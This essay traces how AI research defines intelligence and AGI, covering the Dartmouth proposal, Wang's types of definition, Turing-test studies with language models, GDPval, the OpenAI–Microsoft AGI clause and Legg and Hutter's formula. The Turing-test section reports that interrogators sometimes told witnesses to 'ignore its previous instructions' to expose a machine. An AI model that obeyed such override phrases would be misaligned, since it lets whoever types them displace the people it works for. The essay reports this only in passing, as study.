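# How AI research defines the intelligence it aims to build, and whether its goals are deliberated

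## What it means for AI research to have a target

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research on making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as using language, planning or learning from experience. The field has had that name since 1955, but its researchers still do not agree on what intelligence is. They cannot take a definition from psychology, because psychologists have had much the same trouble defining human intelligence, as Gignac and Szodorai (2024) note in *Defining Intelligence*.

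A field can do good work without a settled definition of its subject, as chemists did long before anyone drew a firm boundary around chemistry. The computer scientist Pei Wang grants this general point in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). But chemists study substances that already exist, while AI researchers are trying to build something they have not managed to define. Anyone who says they are close to it relies on some idea of what it is. A research programme's *target* is the property or capability that its members say they are trying to produce.

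### Five things that people run together

Whether a chess-playing machine is intelligent depends on how we define intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems". Chess is hard, so by his definition a good chess machine has at least some intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence is flexibility would say the same machine has none.

The *measure* of a machine's strength at chess is its Elo rating, a number computed from its results against other rated players. The rating is also an *operational definition* of chess strength, which means it specifies the observations that would show whether the thing being defined is present, or how much of it there is. No number of chess games can settle whether the rating also measures intelligence.

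The *threshold* is the score or condition at which people count the target as reached. For decades the popular threshold in chess was beating the world champion, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997 when it defeated Garry Kasparov. Nothing on the rating scale singles out that point, and people could instead have chosen beating a decent club player or playing perfectly.

Two laboratories could build chess machines with identical ratings and still disagree about whether the work had succeeded, because their aims differed. If both machines win by examining millions of positions, a laboratory that wanted to win has succeeded, but one that wanted to learn how grandmasters choose a move has learned rather little.

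The last element is the *end*, which is what people want a system for, as distinct from what it can do. A chess machine might train beginners, help professionals prepare or sell computers. The end can conflict with the measure. A beginner gets little from an opponent that never loses, so the machine with the highest rating may well not be the best one for teaching beginners.

A machine's win over a champion does not by itself show that the machine is intelligent. It takes a further argument to show that the field has done what it set out to do, and another to show that this is what we wanted. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without making these arguments.

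### A conjecture in place of a definition

The field's founders did not start from a definition. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months of the next summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. People had thought about thinking machines long before, as McCarthy stressed in a later recollection, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), but the proposal is usually credited with the phrase "artificial intelligence".

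In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every aspect of learning, and any other feature of intelligence, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

This is a bold claim that a sufficiently precise description exists for each feature of intelligence, but it does not specify the features, provide a way to recognise one, or include any of the descriptions. In effect, the four men bet that definitions would turn up piece by piece as the work went on.

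Their seven topics included programming computers, using language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity, and they were candid about how little they had worked out. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples. They guessed that creativity is orderly thinking plus some well-guided randomness, and called this guess "clearly incomplete". They came closest to an exact definition with the term "well-defined problem", which means a problem where a mechanical test can tell whether a proposed answer is valid. Finding a checkmate in three moves is a well-defined problem in this sense, but building an intelligent machine is not.

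The Dartmouth proposal gave the field its name and described a target, but the four proposers' joint text contains almost nothing about purpose. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". These are all abilities. The proposers did not say who needed such machines, or why anyone should want to hand those problems over. They were only asking for money for one summer of basic research, and nobody expects a grant application to settle what a technology is for. Even that request was ambitious. According to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of biological and medical research was unsure whether the foundation would fund so visionary a project.

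### Understanding minds, building tools, and the name AGI

A psychologist and an engineer could both accept the Dartmouth conjecture while pursuing different aims. The psychologist has the scientific aim of understanding some part of the mind by building a working model of it, while the engineer wants a useful machine and does not much care whether it resembles a mind. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, tie the original programme closely to the scientific aim, since its members hoped to model natural intelligence and then run the models on computers. The programme faltered during the "AI winter", which they date to roughly 1975 to 1995, and split into technical specialities with their own names, such as pattern recognition and data mining. When the term "AI" came back into fashion, its meaning had begun to shift from a research programme towards a set of methods.

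McCarthy didn't fit either side of this split. In a 1974 review, quoted in the University at Buffalo's list of definitions of AI, he said that researchers should study the structure of information and of problem solving independently of applications and of how animals or humans do it.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and neighbouring fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents could choose several research goals, and 72.5% chose adding to scientific knowledge, 58.1% creating practically useful technology, and only 16.2% creating intelligent technology. Højer and colleagues suspect that even 16.2% is too high, because the respondents were mostly Western academics who had volunteered for a survey about intelligence.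 The sample is a poor guide to the companies that build the largest systems. The results still suggest that many people who work on or around AI do not have intelligence as their target.

That indifference predates the survey and explains where the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) came from. According to Wang, early researchers openly aimed to build machines comparable to the human mind, but several ambitious projects, including the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation computers, missed their declared goals. To survive, the mainstream turned to practical problems and single mental functions. Serious people avoided the topic of "general-purpose intelligence", and the aim shrank to what Wang calls "smart tools". The minority who still wanted to pursue the original goal needed a new label because "AI" no longer meant that. They tried "human-level AI" and "strong AI",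 and in 2007 two works, one by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and the other by Wang and Goertzel, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

People now use AGI to mean AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks, but they disagree about how wide the range must be and which humans to compare it with. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or some average of everybody. Many of the researchers who adopted the term in the 2000s used it to make a more specific claim, that a general system differs in kind from a collection of special-purpose ones. They therefore thought that conventional AI was heading in the wrong direction and that further progress in it would not produce a general system.

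### What a working definition has to do

A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word. For AI that is easy and useless: AI is whatever AI researchers do. A *working definition* prescribes a use, and in doing so sets a project's goal. Wang argues that everyone in the field has one, including those who think the whole discussion a waste of time, because their choice of problems and tests gives it away. To judge working definitions he takes over four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up in 1950 for defining probability. (He is not alone in this: Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, starts from Carnap as well.)

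The first requirement is *similarity* to ordinary use. A definition that ordinary people fail to satisfy describes something other than intelligence, and one that only humans could ever satisfy rules out artificial intelligence. The definition also should not cover everything. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) reviewed a hundred legal and policy definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI so broadly that their definitions would cover a sundial.

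*Exactness* means that the definition draws a sharp line or, if intelligence comes in degrees, gives a way to determine the degree. Defining intelligence as "the capacity for thought" is not exact, because "thought" still needs a definition. *Fruitfulness* matters to a builder because a fruitful definition specifies which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Wang values *simplicity* because a simple concept is easier to think with.

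The four criteria conflict. The Elo rating is exact and simple, but it fails on similarity as a definition of intelligence, because most people would score badly and nobody would call them stupid for it. Wang admits that the final choice is a compromise and that each researcher weights the criteria subjectively. Researchers can therefore use the criteria to identify a bad definition, but the criteria will not make a psychologist and an engineer agree on a good one. They also do not cover whether anybody should want the thing defined, since fruitfulness here means fruitfulness for research.

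Wang then sorts the existing definitions by how they require a computer to resemble a human. He describes each by its streams of inputs *P*, internal states *S* and actions *A*, and writes *C* for the computer, *H* for the human and ≈ for "is similar to". The chess examples are added here to illustrate his scheme.

| Type | What has to be similar | A chess machine that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
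| Structure | Inputs, states and actions: P<sub>C</sub> ≈ P<sub>H</sub>, S<sub>C</sub> ≈ S<sub>H</sub>, A<sub>C</sub> ≈ A<sub>H</sub> | A simulation of a player's brain |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions: P<sub>C</sub> ≈ P<sub>H</sub>, A<sub>C</sub> ≈ A<sub>H</sub> | One whose games, blunders included, look like a person's |
| Capability | The solution to a given problem, at some moment | One that finds moves as good as a strong player's |
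| Function | The mapping from one problem to one solution: f<sub>C</sub> ≈ f<sub>H</sub> | One that plans, or learns, in the way people do |
| Principle | The mapping from a whole history of experience to a whole course of action: F<sub>C</sub> ≈ F<sub>H</sub> | One that learns chess by the same general rule by which it learns everything else |

Each type of definition has a weakness. Structural definitions equate intelligence with one way of having it, as if flying meant flying like a bird. Behavioural definitions, most famously the Turing test (can a machine pass for a person in conversation?), exclude any mind that does not act like ours. Functional definitions divide the field into parts that researchers then struggle to put back together. Definitions by principle depend on there being neat principles to find, which many researchers doubt.

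The problem with capability is the most instructive, because people use this type of definition when they want a threshold. Under a common version, a problem needs intelligence if only human minds can solve it, so it stops needing intelligence once a computer solves it. AI then becomes, in a well-worn phrase, "whatever hasn't been done yet". This happened with chess. Deep Blue clearly meets the capability definition but does not obviously meet the other four, which is why people could watch it beat Kasparov and still say, without contradicting themselves, that no intelligence was involved.

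Wang thinks the five types are different goals, and that progress towards one need not be progress towards another, though many researchers hope that they lead to the same result or are parts of the same thing. The case of *superintelligence* supports his view. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition Erler and Müller use, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, superintelligence is possible and perhaps inevitable, since the set that machines can solve keeps growing while ours stays about the same size. If intelligence is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may be faster and stronger than we are, but Wang doesn't think it could have a higher kind of intelligence beyond our comprehension. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a machine and still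 disagree about whether superintelligence is a coherent goal.

Wang himself defines intelligence by a principle, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that this is a theory of intelligence and leaves AI, the research field, undefined. The objection is fair, and it repeats the earlier distinction between a definition and an aim.

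### Asking the experts, and testing the machines

One way to seek an agreed definition of intelligence is to survey people. Monett and Lewis (2018) did this in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, hoping for a "unified message" on the field's goal, and presented their results as preliminary. Wang credits their survey with turning up hundreds of definitions. Monett and Lewis recruited through a public invitation to "a cross sector of professionals", so their results show support only among people who chose to answer. Even a survey without this self-selection would produce a dictionary definition, which records how people commonly use the word. A popular definition may still be a poor goal for research.

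Højer and colleagues asked survey respondents an easier question: which of ten listed abilities and traits are relevant to intelligence. About 86% chose generalization (coping with new types of data and situations), about 83% chose adaptability, and about the same share chose reasoning. Choices hardly varied by field or career stage. This is more agreement than the field's reputation would suggest, though respondents could all choose "reasoning" without agreeing on what reasoning is. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped after the questions about themselves, when the questions about intelligence began.

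That agreement did not extend to how intelligence should be measured. About 62% said that no existing test measures it adequately, and the most popular option, tests of generalization, got 37%.

The field mostly uses *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, a benchmark might contain five hundred chess puzzles and score each system by the share it solves. When the best systems all solve nearly every puzzle, the benchmark has reached *saturation* and can no longer separate them. A score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. A language model that receives the puzzles as text may do poorly. If it can also consult a chess engine, it will do very well, but mostly because of the engine.

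All of this raises the question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named after. Ideally, the makers of a benchmark would start from a specific definition of what they want to measure, but Højer and colleagues concede that there is not yet a solid method for doing this with a concept as loose as "reasoning". The five hundred puzzles are probably a decent test of tactical skill at chess. If the same puzzles were labelled an intelligence test, the scores would not change, but their validity would depend on a definition of intelligence that somebody would have to defend.

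## Defining the target by human performance: conversation, jobs and profit

Someone without a definition of intelligence can still set a threshold for AI by comparing machines with people. People hold conversations and do jobs, and they are intelligent if anything is, so a machine that does these things equally well has reached the target. In Wang's scheme, matching a person's conversation is a definition by behaviour, and matching a worker's output is a definition by capability.

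This approach is attractive because we can often recognise a good performance without a theory of it. An experienced lawyer can tell a sound contract from a bad one without knowing how the drafter's mind works. But someone still has to choose which performance to measure, whom to compare it with and under what conditions. These choices settle much of what a definition of intelligence would have settled.

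### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions, and the interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

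In the version of the Turing test that most researchers now treat as standard, an interrogator exchanges text messages with one person and one machine. Both claim to be the human, and the interrogator must decide which one is. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Using text hides the machine's body and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing argued that if we cannot tell the two apart under these conditions, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

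The commonly cited pass mark of fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes comes from a separate prediction, according to *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about machines that imitate particular individuals. The prediction was that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide. The study produced 1,023 usable games, with a median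 length of eight messages.

Some models received only short instructions saying that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, plus some background information. Others were also given a *persona*, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. A machine passes when interrogators do no better than chance, so inattentive interrogators could let it pass. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

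| Machine | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators could usually spot ELIZA, but they chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three games out of four. To address the concern that five-minute games were too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute games and 205 new participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Interrogators still did no better than chance against either language model.

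Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost to the real person in 64% of games, and the student interrogators identified it reliably, so it does not robustly pass. But 64% is below the 70% in Turing's prediction, so anyone who mistakes that prediction for the criterion would have to count this result as a pass.

A newer run, from May 2026, was in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each acting as judge and witness at once, with no time limit. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the preregistered criterion.

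This is weaker evidence than the American result. The data are compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. The study also included no simple program like ELIZA to test whether judges could identify an obvious machine. The judges did have reasons for their answers, though. Many treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, which reflected an outdated view of how machines write. In the 23 answers where they explicitly relied on it, they were right twice, wrong fifteen times and undecided six times.

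### What a pass is evidence of

Segersven and Henttonen had asked the model to write its own instructions for the game. In English translation, the aim it wrote for itself was "not to appear intelligent or helpful, but to appear credible as an ordinary person". Following that aim helps a model win the game, which is a problem for anyone who uses the game to detect intelligence. Turing had anticipated this. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds over an addition sum and then gets it wrong.

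The American interrogators mostly did not look for intelligence either, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts rested on a witness *not* knowing something a machine would know. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. This explains how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the humans. It also means results will shift as people's ideas about machines change, even if the machines stay the same.

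The philosopher Ned Block had raised a deeper objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed and store them in a table. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. This machine would converse as well as its programmers can, but it would only look up replies, and all the intelligence in them would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it, so no test of behaviour alone can define intelligence.

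The usual reply is that the table could never exist. Suppose, conservatively, that an interrogator can choose from a million sensible messages at each turn. The table needs an entry for every sequence of them. A conversation of eight messages contains four from the interrogator, so it needs about (10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> entries. The fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages, eleven of them from the interrogator, which requires about 10<sup>66</sup> entries. The Earth contains roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. Any real machine that handles such conversations must therefore work out its answers in a way that needs far less storage.

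Block accepted that nobody could build the machine, but his claim was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be conceivable. I think both sides are right, because they are making different claims. The lookup table shows that passing the test is not what intelligence *is*, but passing could still be good evidence of intelligence in machines of realistic size. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, contains about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> adjustable numbers, far too few to hold even the smaller table.

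However, the size argument assumes that interrogators explore the whole space of possible conversations, when they mostly ask about each other's day. A modest stock of conversational patterns might handle many of these questions. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but they rarely did so. Segersven and Henttonen instead defend the test on the grounds that fluent conversation ordinarily takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long membership of a community. That is a fair point about people, but Block's machine would converse fluently without such knowledge, and whether language models do the same is in dispute.

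### From conversation to paid work

The American computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted a test that did not require machines to deceive people, for example by pretending to be bad at arithmetic. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he proposed the *employment test*, under which machines have human-level intelligence when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress as the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so it can register partial success.

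Separate machines, one for each job, could pass Nilsson's employment test. He argued instead for general systems that could learn and be taught any of thousands of jobs, much as new employees are. But this was advice about how to reach the target, and a numerical version of the test can easily leave it out.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, adopted a definition similar to the employment test. Its Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard divides this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every step. The wording seems more concrete than "the capacity for thought", but its terms are still loose enough that two honest people could apply it to the same machine and disagree.

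The Charter does not specify whether "work" includes physical labour. If it does, AGI requires robots, or at least a system that can control them. If it covers only what people can do at a computer, a system could be AGI and still be unable to change the sheets on a hospital bed. The Charter also does not specify which year's work counts. Because technology destroys some occupations and creates others, a machine that outperformed people at most of the work of 2018 might not do so at the work of 2030.

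Whether work is "economically valuable" depends on who values it. Market prices, the obvious measure, leave out unpaid work. Parents who look after their own child do the same work as a nanny but are paid nothing. A machine can also lower the market value of work by mastering it. Once software translates documents for almost nothing, the price of translation falls, so translation counts for less in any total weighted by price. Chess similarly lost its standing as a sign of intelligence after computers mastered it.

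The meaning of "most" depends on whether we count workers or wages. An economy might have 60 carers who earn $20,000 a year each and 40 lawyers who earn $100,000 each. A machine that did all of the lawyers' work and none of the carers' would then do most of the work as measured by wages (77%), but not by number of workers (40%).

The Charter's definition, like other definitions of AGI, also leaves unclear which humans to compare with. Because it refers to "systems" in the plural, it might admit a collection of specialist systems, which Nilsson hoped to avoid. The definition can still serve as a statement of an aim, since a company can work towards "most economically valuable work" for years without settling the borderline cases. These ambiguities become a problem when someone has to decide whether the company has achieved its aim.

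### GDPval and the sampling of jobs

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark that makes many of these choices explicit. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduces it as part of the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. A language model classified the tasks as digital or non-digital. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses, editors and estate agents, together earn about $3 trillion a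 year.

They then hired people with an average of 14 years' experience to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product the expert made, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, a small occupation counts as much as a large one, so the overall score does not represent a share of the economy.

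To score the work, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two unlabelled products, one from a model and one from a person. This takes over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders might still have recognised a model's work, since some models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable because they judge layout and style as well as correctness, but it means that there is often no settled fact about which product is better.

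In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human product in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026 the figures were 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. Both are OpenAI's measurements of its own models. OpenAI has since moved to a harder internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without an absolute score, outsiders can't tell from this gain how close the model is to an expert.

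The usual headline figure counts ties as wins for the model. If graders call a fifth of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, a model exactly as good as the experts scores 60% rather than 50%. A tie also doesn't meet the Charter's requirement that systems *outperform* humans. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, shows the stricter win rate by default.

### Why a task is not a job

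A good accountant does more than produce the spreadsheet she was asked for. She notices that the figures from one office look odd, finds out whom to ask, and redoes the work when the client changes the question. GDPval tests little of this, because the model gets the full context in the request and makes only one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded manual work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. They describe the result as a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work.

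They tested how much the full context matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter requests left out where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the product. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Working out the context is a large part of many jobs, so the original score overstates how ready the model was to do them.

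Checking is another part of the job that a win rate leaves out. Suppose that a worker gives the task to a model, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues write her expected time as

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its product, H the time the person needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's product is good enough, for which they use its win rate. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes and w was 0.39. The total comes to about 360 minutes. The model alone was some 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert who used it finished only about 1.12 times as fast as one who did not. Even if w were 1, so that every product was good enough, she would still spend 109 minutes checking, and the gain would be about 3.6 times. The formula also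 ignores the cost of a disastrous error that slips through. When other experts looked at the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated roughly 3% of its products as catastrophic if used in real life.

Later work tries to get closer to real jobs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents 83 further tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval leaves out, with more source files to read. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released a test called GDPx in November 2026, in which models spend up to eight hours in a simulated workplace and have to find the relevant facts themselves. In one case, they must search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. We can't attribute the whole gap between 12% and 83% to missing context, because GDPx covers different and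 probably harder work and scores it differently.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, offers a little evidence on whether GDPval gains carry over to what people do. Across 19 kinds of business department, use of OpenAI's strongest models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the relevant GDPval tasks, with a correlation of 0.34. With only 19 departments, that correlation could easily be due to chance. The study also measures how often people send requests to a model, rather than whether the model can do their jobs.

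### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years a great deal of money depended on whether AGI had been achieved. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. According to the software developer Simon Willison, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), a clause in the companies' agreement would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter had been written for a mission statement and was not precise enough for a contract.

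OpenAI and Microsoft apparently defined AGI by profit. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement between the two companies, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion, according to the documents.

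The profit test makes no sense as a definition of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a mediocre product with no competitors, and a brilliant system might earn nothing if rivals offered one just as good for free. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because an investor who will lose its rights when AGI arrives wants to secure its return first. It was a threshold for protecting Microsoft's interests, presented as a threshold for AI. It was also harder to apply than it looks, because the reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, which requires a forecast and can't be settled by adding up past earnings.

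In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Less now depended on that declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. But OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last until AGI.

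On 27 February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. They amended the agreement again on 27 April.

| What depended on AGI | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | Exclusive until AGI | No longer exclusive; licence runs through 2032 |
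| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The new payments run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from the companies' wording that the AGI clause is dead, as does the Microsoft specialist Mary Jo Foley in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more explicit in September 2026 at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a model whose status as AGI is disputed. He said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Axios reported and the newsletter Tech Trenches relayed.

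### What an adjudicator would have needed

The panel never had to give a public verdict. Suppose, though, that OpenAI had declared AGI in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 at 83.0% on GDPval, and that the contract had used the Charter's wording. OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare early, because verification would have ended its payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft would have had a financial reason to resist.

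OpenAI could have pointed to 44 occupations and $3 trillion in wages. Microsoft could have replied that the benchmark leaves out manual work, that the model received every task with its context attached, and that ties should not count as wins. These objections are about what the definition means, so more testing would not settle them. The panel would have had to decide which work counts and how to add it up, which would have meant writing the definition rather than applying it. Experts are no better placed to write it than the two companies, although they may be less biased.

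So an adjudicator needs the parties to make these choices before either side knows whom the choices will favour. The parties have to fix the list of work, the people to compare with, the weights, the score that counts as success and how much help the system may have. They also have to agree who can start the process, and let the adjudicator test the system directly, since a developer's own scores won't persuade an opponent. Under the October 2025 announcement, OpenAI would declare AGI and the panel would check the declaration. The announcement did not cover what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. It also did not include the criterion the panel was to apply, so outsiders could not have checked the panel's verdict.

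Jones and Bergen met most of these conditions with a much smaller budget. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, set a time limit and a rule for passing, and included a machine that ought to fail. Another team could follow the same procedure and get a result that both sides would have to accept, but it would only show who seems human in a short chat. As with the profit test, it is easy to judge whether a machine has met this definition, but the definition misses what people cared about.

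In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a date and a cap for the payments instead of trying to write a better definition of AGI. A judge can enforce both terms without having to decide what intelligence is.

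## Defining intelligence as success across all possible environments

For a panel to judge a claim of AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to agree on a list of work and how to weight each item. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, published a definition that seems to need no such agreement. Its list contains every environment a computer could simulate, and a formula sets their weights.

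### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy informal definitions, of which 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They noticed three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

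Legg and Hutter leave reasoning, memory and learning out of their definition because they treat these abilities as means to success. An agent that couldn't learn would fail in many environments, so the definition implicitly requires learning. An agent could also succeed through abilities that humans lack.

Legg and Hutter's definition counts any goal, leaving out a condition of social or cultural value that appears elsewhere in the collection. The psychologist Howard Gardner defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings", and another psychologist, Stoddard, listed "social value" as a requirement. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

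### The formula

To make "a wide range" exact, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the *environment* sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because an agent may not understand language. A dog, for example, can learn a trick from treats without understanding an explanation of it.

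In their example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time, and one who always guesses two heads wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

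The *expected value* V is the average total reward an agent would collect in an environment if it went through it many times. Legg and Hutter only include environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the others by giving larger rewards.

They then had to combine infinitely many values of V into one score. Equal weights are impossible, because infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity or zero. They gave simpler environments more weight and defended this choice with a typical IQ question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it produces 58 for k = 5. We mark 10 as correct because we prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor.

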